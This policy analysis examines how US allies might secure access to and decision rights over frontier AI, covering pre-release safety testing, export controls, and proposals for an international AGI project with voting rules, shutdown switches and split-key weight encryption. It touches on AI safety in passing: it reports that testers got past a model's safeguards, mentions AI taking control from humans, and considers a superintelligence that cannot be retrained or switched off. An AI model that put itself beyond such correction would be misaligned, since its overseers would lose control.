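The institute has less influence over whether a model is released at all. It tested Fable and Mythos before their launch in June. In the Lords debate, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. He asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches in Britain. The minister confirmed the tests but did not take up the proposal, saying that existing sector regulators were best placed to handle the risks. SC Media also reported that the institute got past the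 safeguards on Fable's final launch version. The institute's findings are not known to have delayed any release.

Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon had reported a weakness in the same model, and forced the model off the market. The two findings may have differed in seriousness, and Anthropic could reasonably have thought a narrow weakness did not justify a delay. But Britain could only advise the company, whereas the United States could overrule it.

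The law the peer wanted would have given Britain part of that power. The law could have kept a dangerous model away from British users, but Anthropic could still have released the model everywhere else. The law would also have done nothing about a model that a developer used only inside its own American data centres.

Even pre-release testing is at the developer's discretion. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it reportedly did not let the institute test it first, although comparable American organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a wider protectionist trend among American developers. Anthropic gave no reason, so it is unclear whether Washington was involved. The Next Web's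 *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that ENISA finally received Mythos 5, by then the older version, that same week.

The relationship continued. The British government said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. Still, an ally that relies on goodwill can have full access to one company's model and no access to another's in the same month.

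### Computers on allied soil

No US ally appears to hold a fixed share of an American AI data centre, the way Europe holds 8.3 percent of the space station's pooled resources. Some allies are buying their own computers instead. Japan's Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). It will use them to develop Japanese models for robots and industry.

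This gives Japan more secure access than a share of use would, because Washington cannot deduct hours from the cluster before Japan gets its part, and installed chips would keep working through a dispute. But the chips are American, so Brookings considers the project exposed to US jurisdiction. Washington could attach licence conditions to advanced chips, which would especially threaten future deliveries and replacements. In 2025 it imposed a licence requirement on one type of Nvidia chip for China, then reversed it. Japan could expect better treatment than China, which is a rival, but the June order shows that the United States is also willing to apply export controls to its allies.

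Computers are also of limited use without a model to run on them. If Japan lost access to the best American models, it could run its own models or ones with freely downloadable weights, but Noetra would not give it a copy of Fable. The same would apply to the data centres that Chatham House says American partnerships are funding in Norway and the United Arab Emirates.

### Pax Silica and the talks with China

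Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, had 24 signatories by September. It deals with minerals, chips, computing and models, and it can help its members withstand Chinese pressure. It doesn't seem to give them a vote on American decisions, or even a right to advance notice. Japan and South Korea had signed before June, but the Commerce Department's order covered their citizens like any other foreigners. The EU signed in late June, while Washington was still withholding both models from it.

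Signing may also bring obligations. In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter which said that Pax Silica was a commitment and that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The main target was probably a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers with no ties to China. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. If it did, an ally that signed hoping for more influence might find it harder to develop an alternative to American models.

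The main proposals for controlling frontier AI would not give allies a say either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a US law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a power for the US government to block risky training. This might make allies safer, since a dangerous training run in California could harm them too, but they would depend on American officials to judge the danger and act on it.

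The United States has dealt with China directly on strategy. In September, the two countries announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Their presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Two governments can agree faster than twenty, which is a good reason to keep such talks small. But Japan and South Korea were not included, even though they would be badly exposed if the talks failed.

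### What an ally could refuse

None of these arrangements gives an ally a right that binds the United States. Britain's testing is voluntary, Pax Silica has no known voting rule, and a contract with Anthropic did not protect a foreign customer once the Commerce Department intervened. Researchers at the University of Surrey therefore advise countries to negotiate guarantees of access between governments, which would at least give an ally an American promise it could cite. Britain's experience with the F-35 suggests that such a promise should be very specific.

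The defaults favour the developer and Washington. If the British institute objects to a release, the company can still release the model. Foreign users have no access if the Commerce Department requires a licence and does not grant one. Allies therefore cannot stop a dangerous model from reaching the world market or ensure that they can keep using a useful one.

The law gives allies little means of enforcing access. Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued in June after its developers in Canada lost access, and export experts told Reuters that the order was legally doubtful because users reach these models remotely. A court might therefore limit such orders one day, but it would do so because the department had exceeded its powers under American law. Congress could change that law, and the ruling would not give Canada a say in decisions about access.

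The allies' physical leverage is stronger. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, materials and memory that the American AI industry needs. British ministers want Britain to develop technologies "that no one else can do without", and are putting £1.1 billion into AI hardware. But a country that stopped deliveries would hurt its own firms at once, while American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. The Commerce Department cut off the allies' access in an evening and lifted the order 18 days later, which was probably too short a time for a shortage of memory chips to affect anyone's models.

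## Proposed AGI projects: who would get the output and who would decide

Researchers have published several designs for a joint AGI project. Only one of the four compared here includes a voting rule. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed that design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and called it "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation.

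*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed making one international project the only legal developer of advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a US-led partnership of allied governments and AI companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) left the United States out of its proposed project.

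| Design | Members contribute | Members get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Money, goods or services, and a promise not to train frontier models elsewhere | A share of profit, access to models, the right to buy advanced chips | The United States on most matters; the United States and at least five of eight allies on major ones |
| US-led partnership | Money, chips, staff, energy | Online access to models, or a licensed copy of the weights | The United States, after informing or consulting the others |
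| Project without the United States | Money, computers, data, staff | Licences and access, possibly scaled to contribution | Appointed managers under the members' oversight; no voting rule yet |
| MAGIC | Support for the project and a ban on large training runs elsewhere | An equitable share of the benefits | Not specified |

### What members of Intelsat for AGI would pay and get

MacAskill's project would have nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the Five Eyes group. The other four, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out so that China will be more likely to join later as an ordinary member.

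The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them, with each investing in proportion to its share. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not attacked a member or trained very large models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

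MacAskill writes that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight allies would together pay at least $150 billion toward a run of that size, or about $19 billion each on average. They could pay some of it in goods and services.

They would also promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved. In return, they would get a share of the profits in proportion to their investment and the right to buy advanced chips. Like non-members in good standing, they could buy online access to the models the project chose to open up and would have a promise that nobody would use its AI to violate their sovereignty.

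Under these proposals, an ally's share of use would mostly be a share of profit. Hart warned that whoever runs a business can shrink its profit. None of the proposals includes a fixed share of computing time, comparable to Europe's 8.3 percent of the space station's resources.

### Counting the votes

Votes would be allocated by equity, and most decisions would need a simple majority. With 52 of a possible 100 votes, the United States could make those decisions alone.

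Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If only the founders vote, the United States has 52 of 67 votes, about 78 percent, so it meets the first condition alone, and the allies cannot meet it without the United States. The only check on the United States is the second condition, which requires it to get the agreement of five of the eight allies, so any four can block a decision.

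The allies most likely to bargain together could block a major decision in groups of four. The four Five Eyes allies could do it, and so could the four chip-supplying countries, or Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. But if one member of the group gave way, the United States would have the fifth ally it needs.

Under the Penrose and Banzhaf count, the United States is decisive in all 93 combinations that pass, of which 56 include five allies, 28 include six, 8 include seven and 1 includes all eight. An ally is decisive only when exactly four of the other seven allies agree, which can happen in 35 ways. The total for all nine founders is 93 + (8 × 35) = 373, so the United States has about 25 percent of the voting power and each ally has about 9 percent.

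New Zealand would therefore have as much power over major decisions as Japan, no matter how much more Japan invested. It might not get a seat on the board of governors, though, because a seat requires more than 1 percent of the investment. The eight allies would average 1.9 percent each, and New Zealand has by far the smallest economy of the eight.

Together the allies have three-quarters of the voting power, but all of it is power to block.

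The result also depends on which equity carries votes. MacAskill gives votes only to countries, so companies' shares would not count. It is less clear whether the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing outside the project would carry votes.

| Equity that carries votes | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the United States needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
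| All but the reserved 10 percent | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| All but 23 percent that companies have bought | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| The founders' only | 67 | 78% | None |

If all equity counts, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points for a two-thirds majority, and the eight allies together hold 15. Without votes from outside the founding group, it would need all eight, so even an ally with half a percent could block the majority. But the plan lets China buy equity and sets no limit on how much one country can hold. If China bought 15 percent, it could give the United States a two-thirds majority, and the count of founders would again be the allies' only protection.

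The draft treaty that MacAskill attached to his plan lacks that protection. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but does not mention a count of founders. The United States could therefore make major decisions alone whenever 78 or fewer votes were in use. This would probably be true at the start, because the last 23 percent of the equity goes on sale in stages. It would remain true if companies bought nearly all of that equity.

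The list of major decisions also includes amendments to the treaty, so a United States with two-thirds of the votes could rewrite the treaty by itself. In ITER, any member can block an amendment. The lack of a similar veto may be an oversight in what MacAskill describes as work in progress, but the allies would have to correct it before signing.

### Safety, deployment and strategy

The draft treaty treats these as major decisions:

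- which company develops the AI, and whether a company gets the right to commercialise it
- limits on the *model spec*, the document that sets out how a model should behave, for example to stop it from being loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model and when to release its weights
- which countries may join and which are in good standing
- amendments and enforcement

The allies have the most power over deployment, because the model stays inside the project if four founders refuse. But the draft does not define deployment, and a project could use a model internally for months to write code, run experiments and design its successor. If that does not count as deployment, the United States could approve it by simple majority.

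A two-thirds vote would be needed to adopt a *responsible scaling policy*, which typically sets out what a developer must do as its models reach more dangerous levels of ability. The allies would have a say in writing the policy, at least under the rule that counts founders. But applying the policy is not on the list of decisions that need a two-thirds vote, so if a test gave an ambiguous result and four allies wanted to stop a training run, the United States could decide that the policy did not require a pause.

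*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommended a safer default for a purely American project. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would approve or reject the training of new models, and the developers would have to make a case at each checkpoint that continuing was safe. The proposal gave foreign governments no role, but allies could ask for the same checkpoints and for some of the board's seats.

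MacAskill's list covers strategy least. It omits military use and any negotiations with China except those about membership and good standing. It also omits permission for a member to train a large model of its own, so the United States could apparently use its simple majority to refuse Britain permission and grant it to an American company. If the United States broke the rules, the other members could not punish it, because enforcement needs two-thirds of the votes and they have at most 48%.

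The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever came first, and a committee of experts could decide whether AGI had been developed. Like the Intelsat founders' promise to renegotiate, this requirement would help the allies only if the American lead had shrunk by then.

### Switches, split keys and data centres

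MacAskill proposes safeguards, in addition to votes, to stop the United States from taking full control once the project has built AGI. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and distribute parts among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

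One way to divide control of the weights is *Shamir's secret sharing*, which MacAskill mentions as a possibility. The project could lock the weights with a digital key, which is just a very large number. It would then choose a random curve of the form

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵,

where *k* is the key, and give each founder one point on the curve. Six points are enough to work out the whole curve, and so the key. With five points, every possible key fits equally well, so five founders who pool what they have learn nothing. (The real calculation uses a kind of arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock.)

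Any six founders could unlock the weights, so six of the eight allies could do it without the United States, although they could never outvote it. Washington would therefore probably ask for a key that required its part.

The more serious difficulty is that a project has to unlock a model to use it. Some chips can keep data encrypted until just before they process it, but half of the chips would be in the United States, under the physical control of the government the lock is supposed to keep out. The project would also hire one or more companies to develop the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all of which are based in the United States or have a US owner. Their engineers would know how the model works and how to train another. If one of them had an unencrypted copy, the split key would no longer protect the model.

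Suppose the United States has a copy of the model and announces that it is taking over the project. The allies could shut down the half of the computers on their territory. If the model still needed training, a run that depends on computing power would then take about twice as long. If the model were finished, the United States could still run it on the American half.

The allies could also try to shut down the American half. They would have to learn of the takeover before American technicians disconnected the switches, and a government planning a takeover would presumably disconnect them first. Even if the switches worked, the United States could load its copy onto computers outside the project. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent, much of it in private data centres that the switches would not reach.

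If the switch worked and each leader could use it alone, New Zealand could stop a project that would otherwise take four allies' votes to block, and a hacker would need to break into only one of nine systems. If several leaders had to act together, they might be too slow. MacAskill accepts that the United States might refuse such switches. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version to him, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the eight allies together could destroy 15 percent of them.

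Belfield describes a lock that works the other way round, though as part of a separate agreement on controlling chips. The chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with its own cryptographic signature, which he compares to distributing a veto. An ally could prevent a run by withholding its signature, so it would not need to detect a breach in time. But engineers would have to build the lock into new chips, and American companies design most of the leading ones, so allies would need to inspect both the design and the finished chips. Older chips without the lock would still work.

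All of these measures would therefore protect an ally more while the project was building AGI than afterwards. Forethought's study of the original Intelsat left open whether members could enforce commitments at all once one of them had a decisive strategic advantage. Switches and split keys do not settle that question, but they could make a takeover slower and more obvious, which might deter an undecided American government.

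### Why Washington might agree

The main reason MacAskill gives for the United States to accept an international AGI project is that it would give up little. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), such a project could deliver most of its benefits if other countries influenced relatively few decisions and the United States ran everything else day to day.

In exchange, the United States would share the cost with other members and get a monopoly that it largely controlled. It could recruit foreign researchers who might not want to help one country dominate the world, as well as Americans who distrusted their own government. Members could give the project priority for advanced chips and agree not to supply them to countries such as China.

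The chips are probably worth more to Washington than the money. The eight allies would pay for about a sixth of the project, and Abecassis and colleagues note that American companies already expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The United States seems unlikely to let any four allies block deployment in return for a discount of that size. But it can't easily replace the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

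MacAskill also lists threats that allies could make if the United States preferred to build AGI alone. They could withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project. Some countries might threaten cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. He thinks many of these threats are far from likely today but would become more likely if governments believed that AGI was close and that countries without it would lose all power. He recommends that a small group of democracies first form a coalition and then negotiate jointly with the United States.

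MacAskill thinks the project is more likely if American leaders come to expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but he doubts that they will. If they do, it may be because American companies are close to AGI and have most of the chips they need. Forethought itself observed that American dependence on foreign chipmakers could end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI. American leaders might therefore become willing to listen to the allies just as the allies' main threat was weakening, which is a reason for the allies to negotiate before those leaders are convinced.

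### A partnership in which the United States decides

Belfield thinks voting is unlikely. He argues that unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by funding, as at the International Monetary Fund, would each risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it is more likely that the US government would make the decisions, and that its allies and the companies would hear about them or give advice.

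The allies would contribute substantially. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would bring the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada would bring researchers and close intelligence ties, and Canada, France and Scandinavia would supply electricity. The clusters would be in the United States, and US security agencies would protect them.

In exchange, allies would get access to the trained model. The partnership could run the model centrally and let users in each country connect to it, or send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could adapt the model to local needs. Belfield compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations abroad. Inspectors would watch the licensees to prevent them from copying the weights or training the model for dangerous uses.

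An ally with a licensed copy would be much better placed than the foreign customers who lost Fable and Mythos in June 2026. It would still depend on the partnership for the next model, as F-35 owners depend on the United States for software upgrades. Belfield uses the F-35 programme as his main analogy, including for the allies' limited access.

Allies would still be able to object or leave, options that Belfield, borrowing from the economist Albert Hirschman, calls *voice* and *exit*. He thinks the United States would have to keep most of them more or less satisfied or they would withdraw. This is more plausible because the partnership would grow in steps. The partners would start with one pilot model, then decide every year or two whether to buy a new generation of chips and build a larger cluster. Each step would require new money and hardware, which would give allies another chance to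 set conditions. But an ally that left between steps would lose its access and the money it had put into an American data centre.

Belfield argues that the partnership would also reassure China, because the United States could hardly persuade several allies in secret to support a surprise attack. But if the allies only give advice, Washington does not have to persuade them, and China would have reason to feel reassured only if allied staff could see how the United States was using the system and would be willing to speak up.

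### A project without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues wrote for *bridge powers*, their term for countries that have good researchers, data and computers, but not enough of them to keep up with the frontier alone. These countries would pool all three in a few central facilities and a wider network of data centres. Members might contribute in different forms and amounts and receive licences and access in proportion, as in a share of use.

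The blueprint is vaguer about decision rights. Member governments would oversee the project, and its appointed managers would have enough independence to act quickly. The founders would work out the rest, including what share of votes a large contributor such as Germany or Japan should have and whether one member could stop a dangerous training run. Even in a project without the United States, a smaller country could end up in Luxembourg's old position in the European Community, with a vote too small to change the result of a qualified-majority decision.

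Money and chips are the larger obstacles. According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the rest of the G7 had 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues projected that by 2028 a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the cluster for it $20.6 billion. They thought coordinated public investment, including more than €20 billion already committed by the EU, could pay for this, and that better methods could make up for some of the difference in spending.

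Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* was less hopeful, concluding that no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching the superpowers' spending. The blueprint also assumes that members can keep buying American chips, a dependence that would leave the United States with a form of veto over a project it had not joined. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht expects the United States to apply pressure through trade and security cooperation as well, and thinks that only a committed bloc could hold out.

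As a first step, European governments have agreed to work with companies to set up a European Future AI Lab. The lab will start with more than €1 billion and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. This initial funding is a small fraction of the cost of the 2028 cluster in the blueprint. The lab could still help Europe in negotiations with Washington, since a government with its own experienced researchers can better judge the information it gets from an American project.

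### MAGIC and the power to stop

Hausenloy and colleagues were more concerned with preventing a dangerous AGI than with dividing its benefits. In 2023 they proposed that governments ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations everywhere except in a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 had already used about 20 times that much. MAGIC would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and build more capable ones only if it could prove them safe. Otherwise it would stop and wait for new evidence.

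This is a much stronger default than MacAskill's, but someone would have to decide what counted as proof. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, gave that decision to "world leaders and AI experts" without explaining how many had to agree or what would happen if the two groups disagreed. Hausenloy and colleagues expected many countries to take part in the ban but fewer to take part in the most advanced research, for security reasons. Most members would then have to trust the judgement of those involved in that research.

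They wanted MAGIC in a neutral place such as Singapore, where no great power would have the physical control that MacAskill's plan gives the United States. They deliberately did not consider whether governments would agree to any of this. A later proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), centred on a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and stop dangerous research.

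### Speed, security and feasibility

Any project in which allies can block decisions will sometimes be slower than a purely American one. MacAskill lists falling behind competitors among the main risks, along with incompetent management that ends in AI taking control from humans. His plan limits the delay by leaving most decisions to the United States, but major decisions could still come up often. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months later. If the founding countries had to approve each deployment, their experts would need to work alongside the developers all year to keep up.

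MacAskill also wants the project to be far enough ahead to pause for a few months at a critical point. He would fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. These might bring AGI sooner, but he accepts that in exchange for more control over its development. Under his voting rules, the United States would usually decide whether to pause.

The two US-led designs conflict on security. Data centres in several countries would give allies computers they could switch off, but Belfield warns that they would also be less efficient, easier to spy on and harder to monitor. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when its developers spread the work this way. He would rather keep everything in the United States, which would leave allies with no computers to switch off.

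Secrecy laws would add to the difficulty. Forethought notes that even Intelsat struggled to get technical information from military satellite systems because of American arms export rules, and AGI will have far more military uses. Limiting the project to the Five Eyes would make sharing easier, but it would exclude Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands, whose place in the chip industry is the best reason for Washington to want partners.

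Belfield compares private, national and US-led allied projects on seven criteria, and ranks the allied project first on five but last on feasibility. MacAskill tentatively thinks that a joint project is feasible and desirable, but he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan. This is partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to produce AI that does what people want. He also worries that a single project would concentrate too much power. Washington would hold most of that power because it would have 52 percent of the votes.

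## Which right would protect an ally

In a negotiation with Washington, allies would probably have to give up some of their share of use to get more say, or the reverse. There are four main views on what they should want. One is that a share of use is enough. Another is that allies need a say because no share could make up for a disaster. A third is that they need a say mainly to make sure the lead state keeps providing their share. The fourth is that neither right would protect an ally, so it should build its own AI or help stop anyone from building a dangerous one.

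### The case for taking the output

An ally can count its hours of computing time and compare them with the number in the agreement, but it can't count its influence this way. The output from that computing time also brings growth, medical research and better cyber defence, while a small ally's vote may never change a result.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three things a leading AI country could share: resources, access and profits. Access may matter most to allies with strong industries. Leicht argues in *Import imperatives* that no responsible middle power should do without the very best AI, because the chance of needing it for some purposes is too high.

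Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* suggests that access alone might keep allies economically relevant indefinitely. AI creates most of its value in combination with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. Companies that sell a general-purpose technology often keep only a small part of the gains, especially if they compete on price.

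This argument fits today's market better than it fits a joint project. MacAskill's project would have a monopoly on AGI, so no competitor would hold its prices down. An ally that joined to get access would want the treaty to set the price as well as the amount.

*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026) proposes a way to secure access without a treaty. Allies would build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American AI companies. In return, the companies would sell in the allies' markets any model they sell in the United States. Leicht prefers deals with companies because Washington could drop a technology treaty in an unrelated dispute, whereas companies with money in allied data centres would lobby against a cut-off. But the companies could start lobbying only once a cut-off threatened, and in June 2026 Washington withdrew Anthropic's models within a day.

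More seriously, access does not reduce the risks. Leicht himself fears that countries without their own frontier models will by default bear the risks of AI and get few of its benefits.

### Losses that a share cannot make good

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for allying with a superpower in the hope that it wins the race to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The wager succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, and avoids an extremely destructive war. If each had an independent 80 percent chance, the wager would succeed only about half the time. Even after a successful wager, the ally would have no recourse if the superpower later violated its sovereignty.

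The war could start before anyone has superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack as one state gets close to it. Under MacAskill's plan, half of the project's computers would be in allied countries. An attacker would therefore have reason to bomb those countries too, and a tenth of the profits would be poor compensation for that risk.

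MacAskill wants allies to have a say partly to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He writes in Forethought's plan that most of the gains from an international project would come from this protection and from the project's monopoly. He expects members to insist on checks and balances, since each would fear that the others could disempower it.

Still, giving allies a say doesn't automatically make a project safer. They would have to notice a danger in time and care more about it than the Americans did. They might not, and an allied government afraid of China could press for speed.

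### A model with made-up numbers

The choice between a larger share and a say depends heavily on how likely a disaster is. Suppose an ally's expected gain from the project is

(1 − *p*)*qsV* − *pL*,

where *p* is the chance of disaster, *q* is the chance that the lead state honours the ally's share, *s* is that share, *V* is the total benefit and *L* is the ally's loss in a disaster. The ally gets its share only if the project avoids disaster and the lead state then pays.

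The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates. They are based on *V* and *L* both being 1,000, a share of a tenth, and an even chance that the lead state honours it.

| Chance of disaster | Expected gain | With the share doubled | With the risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −55 | −10 | −2.5 |
| 1% | 39.5 | 89 | 44.75 |

At a 10 percent risk of disaster, the ally's expected value is 45 from its share and −100 from the disaster, so halving the risk helps slightly more than doubling the share. At a 1 percent risk, doubling the share helps far more. The two help equally at a risk of about 9 percent.

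Doubling *q* has the same effect as doubling *s*, so an ally would do as well with a tenth that the lead state was certain to provide as with a fifth that it was 50% likely to provide.

If the project goes ahead without the ally, the ally faces the same disaster, gets no share, and expects to lose 100, so joining is still the better choice at −55. Refusing to join makes sense only if refusing would stop the project or make it safer, which is more plausible for a country that supplies chips than for one that supplies money.

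In this model, a vote helps only if it lowers the risk or makes the lead state more likely to deliver the ally's share. To match a doubled share by lowering risk alone, a vote would have to cut a 10 percent risk to about 5.7 percent. If the risk started at 1 percent, eliminating it would add only 10.5, while doubling the share would add 49.5. A vote could also do harm if it slowed the project enough for a less careful rival to win. If the risk then rose from 10 to 12 percent, the ally's total expected loss would be 76.

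The size of the loss, *L*, also matters. Someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone would set *L* far above 1,000. If *L* is 10,000, even a 1 percent risk leaves the ally expecting to lose about 50. So two governments could accept the same formula and still disagree about which right to ask for, because one took the danger more seriously or had more faith in its vote.

### When the lead state stops needing its partners

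The model holds *q* fixed, but *q* could fall as the project succeeds. The United States would need allied chips, staff and perhaps money before AGI, but it might need none of them afterwards.

Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses it to explain why a state might attack a rising rival even if both would prefer peace. In his model, the rival's chance of winning a war is about to increase from *w*₁ to *w*₂. The rival cannot bind itself not to use its new strength to demand more. The declining state does better to attack now if

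δ*w*₂ − *w*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²,

where *c* is the declining state's cost of war and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. If it cares a lot about the future, the right-hand side is tiny. With δ at 0.9, an increase from 50 to 70 percent makes attack rational even if the war costs as much as everything at stake in one period (0.13 against 0.01).

This can happen even if neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger, and may not expect an attack at all.

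An ally would be more likely to withhold chips than to go to war, but it would face much the same choice. Suppose cooperation produces benefits of 100 a year for ten years. If the ally refuses to take part, it can get 25 a year elsewhere, and the lead state gets 60 a year without it. Both would be better off cooperating, with 30 a year going to the ally and 70 to the lead state. But after one year the lead state will have all the chips it needs and can offer the ally just 5 a year. Even if the lead state gave the ally all 100 in the first year, the ally would get only 145 over the decade, compared with 250 if it refused at the start. The ally might therefore reject a deal that would have been good for both.

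The deal itself can cause the shift in power. Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism applies when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Advanced chips are similar because each delivery makes the lead state less dependent on the next one.

Raymond Vernon described a related problem between companies and governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which became known as the *obsolescing bargain*. A government offers a mining company good terms because it wants the investment. Once the company has built a mine, it can't move it, so the government can demand more. According to *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000), Vernon summed up the government's attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" Late in his career, he also noted that investment treaties between governments promised little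 and were easy to breach.

An ally that pays for a data centre in Texas is in the position of the mining company. But if an American company builds a data centre in Canada, the company has an investment it cannot move, which may improve Canada's bargaining position. Any advantage would be limited, because chips soon go out of date and the company could refuse to supply new ones.

There is a good argument that an ally's share needs protection, but it is less clear that a vote would protect it, because a vote is also a promise by the lead state. If the United States no longer needs Japan and is willing to withhold Japan's share, it may be just as willing to ignore Japan's vote. Britain lost its veto over the atomic bomb even though the United States still wanted Britain's uranium.

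### Promises that might survive

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Much of the reasoning also applies to allies. Patell and Guest point out that a government planning to break its word has good reason to make reassuring promises, and even to make sacrifices to appear sincere, until it is strong enough to stop. A sincere government may also lose office or change its mind, and its reputation would restrain it less once it could manage without other countries.

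They see more promise in *escrow*, under which the United States would hand over valuable assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. Someone outside American reach would have to hold the assets, which would need to be worth more than the United States could gain by cheating. If AI made the American economy many times larger, a deposit that looks enormous today might be too small to deter cheating.

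Fearon mentions a different remedy, in which the rising state transfers some of the sources of its new strength. In nineteenth-century Europe, powers that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. An AGI project could give each ally a copy of every new model and enough computers to run it, so that the ally grew stronger along with the lead state. This would do more for the ally than a vote on how to divide the profits, but Washington would worry about theft and what the ally might do with its copy.

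The Forethought article on middle powers suggests designing superintelligence to refuse to help crush those countries. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. But the guarantee would be binding only if Americans could not retrain, replace or switch off the system, which would mean permanently handing political and military power to an AI. The article compares checking such a guarantee to predicting who would win a civil war.

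All of these arrangements would be easier to negotiate early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about the United States and China, arguing that while neither knows which will win, each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. Most allies have no real chance of winning, so they could not offer that trade. They would have to offer chips, sites or political support while the United States still wanted them.

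Allies may not need promises that last forever. Patell and Guest think restraint is easier to achieve if nobody is sure that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage, or if the advantage may be temporary. An American government that expected to need Dutch machines again in five years would have a reason to keep its promises. American voters might also object more to cheating Canada than to cheating China.

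### Building or preventing

Leicht thinks that if the best models matter as much as he fears and Washington proves unreliable, allies would need their own AGI to be fully protected. He estimates that a competitive project would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford that together. But the project would need perhaps 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and, at first, American AI tools for writing code. Washington could withhold both. Leicht also doubts that any finance ministry would agree to pay, and he expects the project not to happen.

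Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about a separate allied project, while the Forethought article advises against one because the allies would struggle to catch up. Even a successful project would protect allies only in part. They would no longer depend on an American promise of access, but an American accident could still kill their citizens, and their own project could also have an accident.

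Smaller forms of cooperation are already common. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* counts 186 cases between 2020 and July 2025 in which middle powers cooperated on technology without the United States or China, in fields such as digital trade, energy and cybersecurity. The institute concludes that this cooperation makes dependence less one-sided but does not end it.

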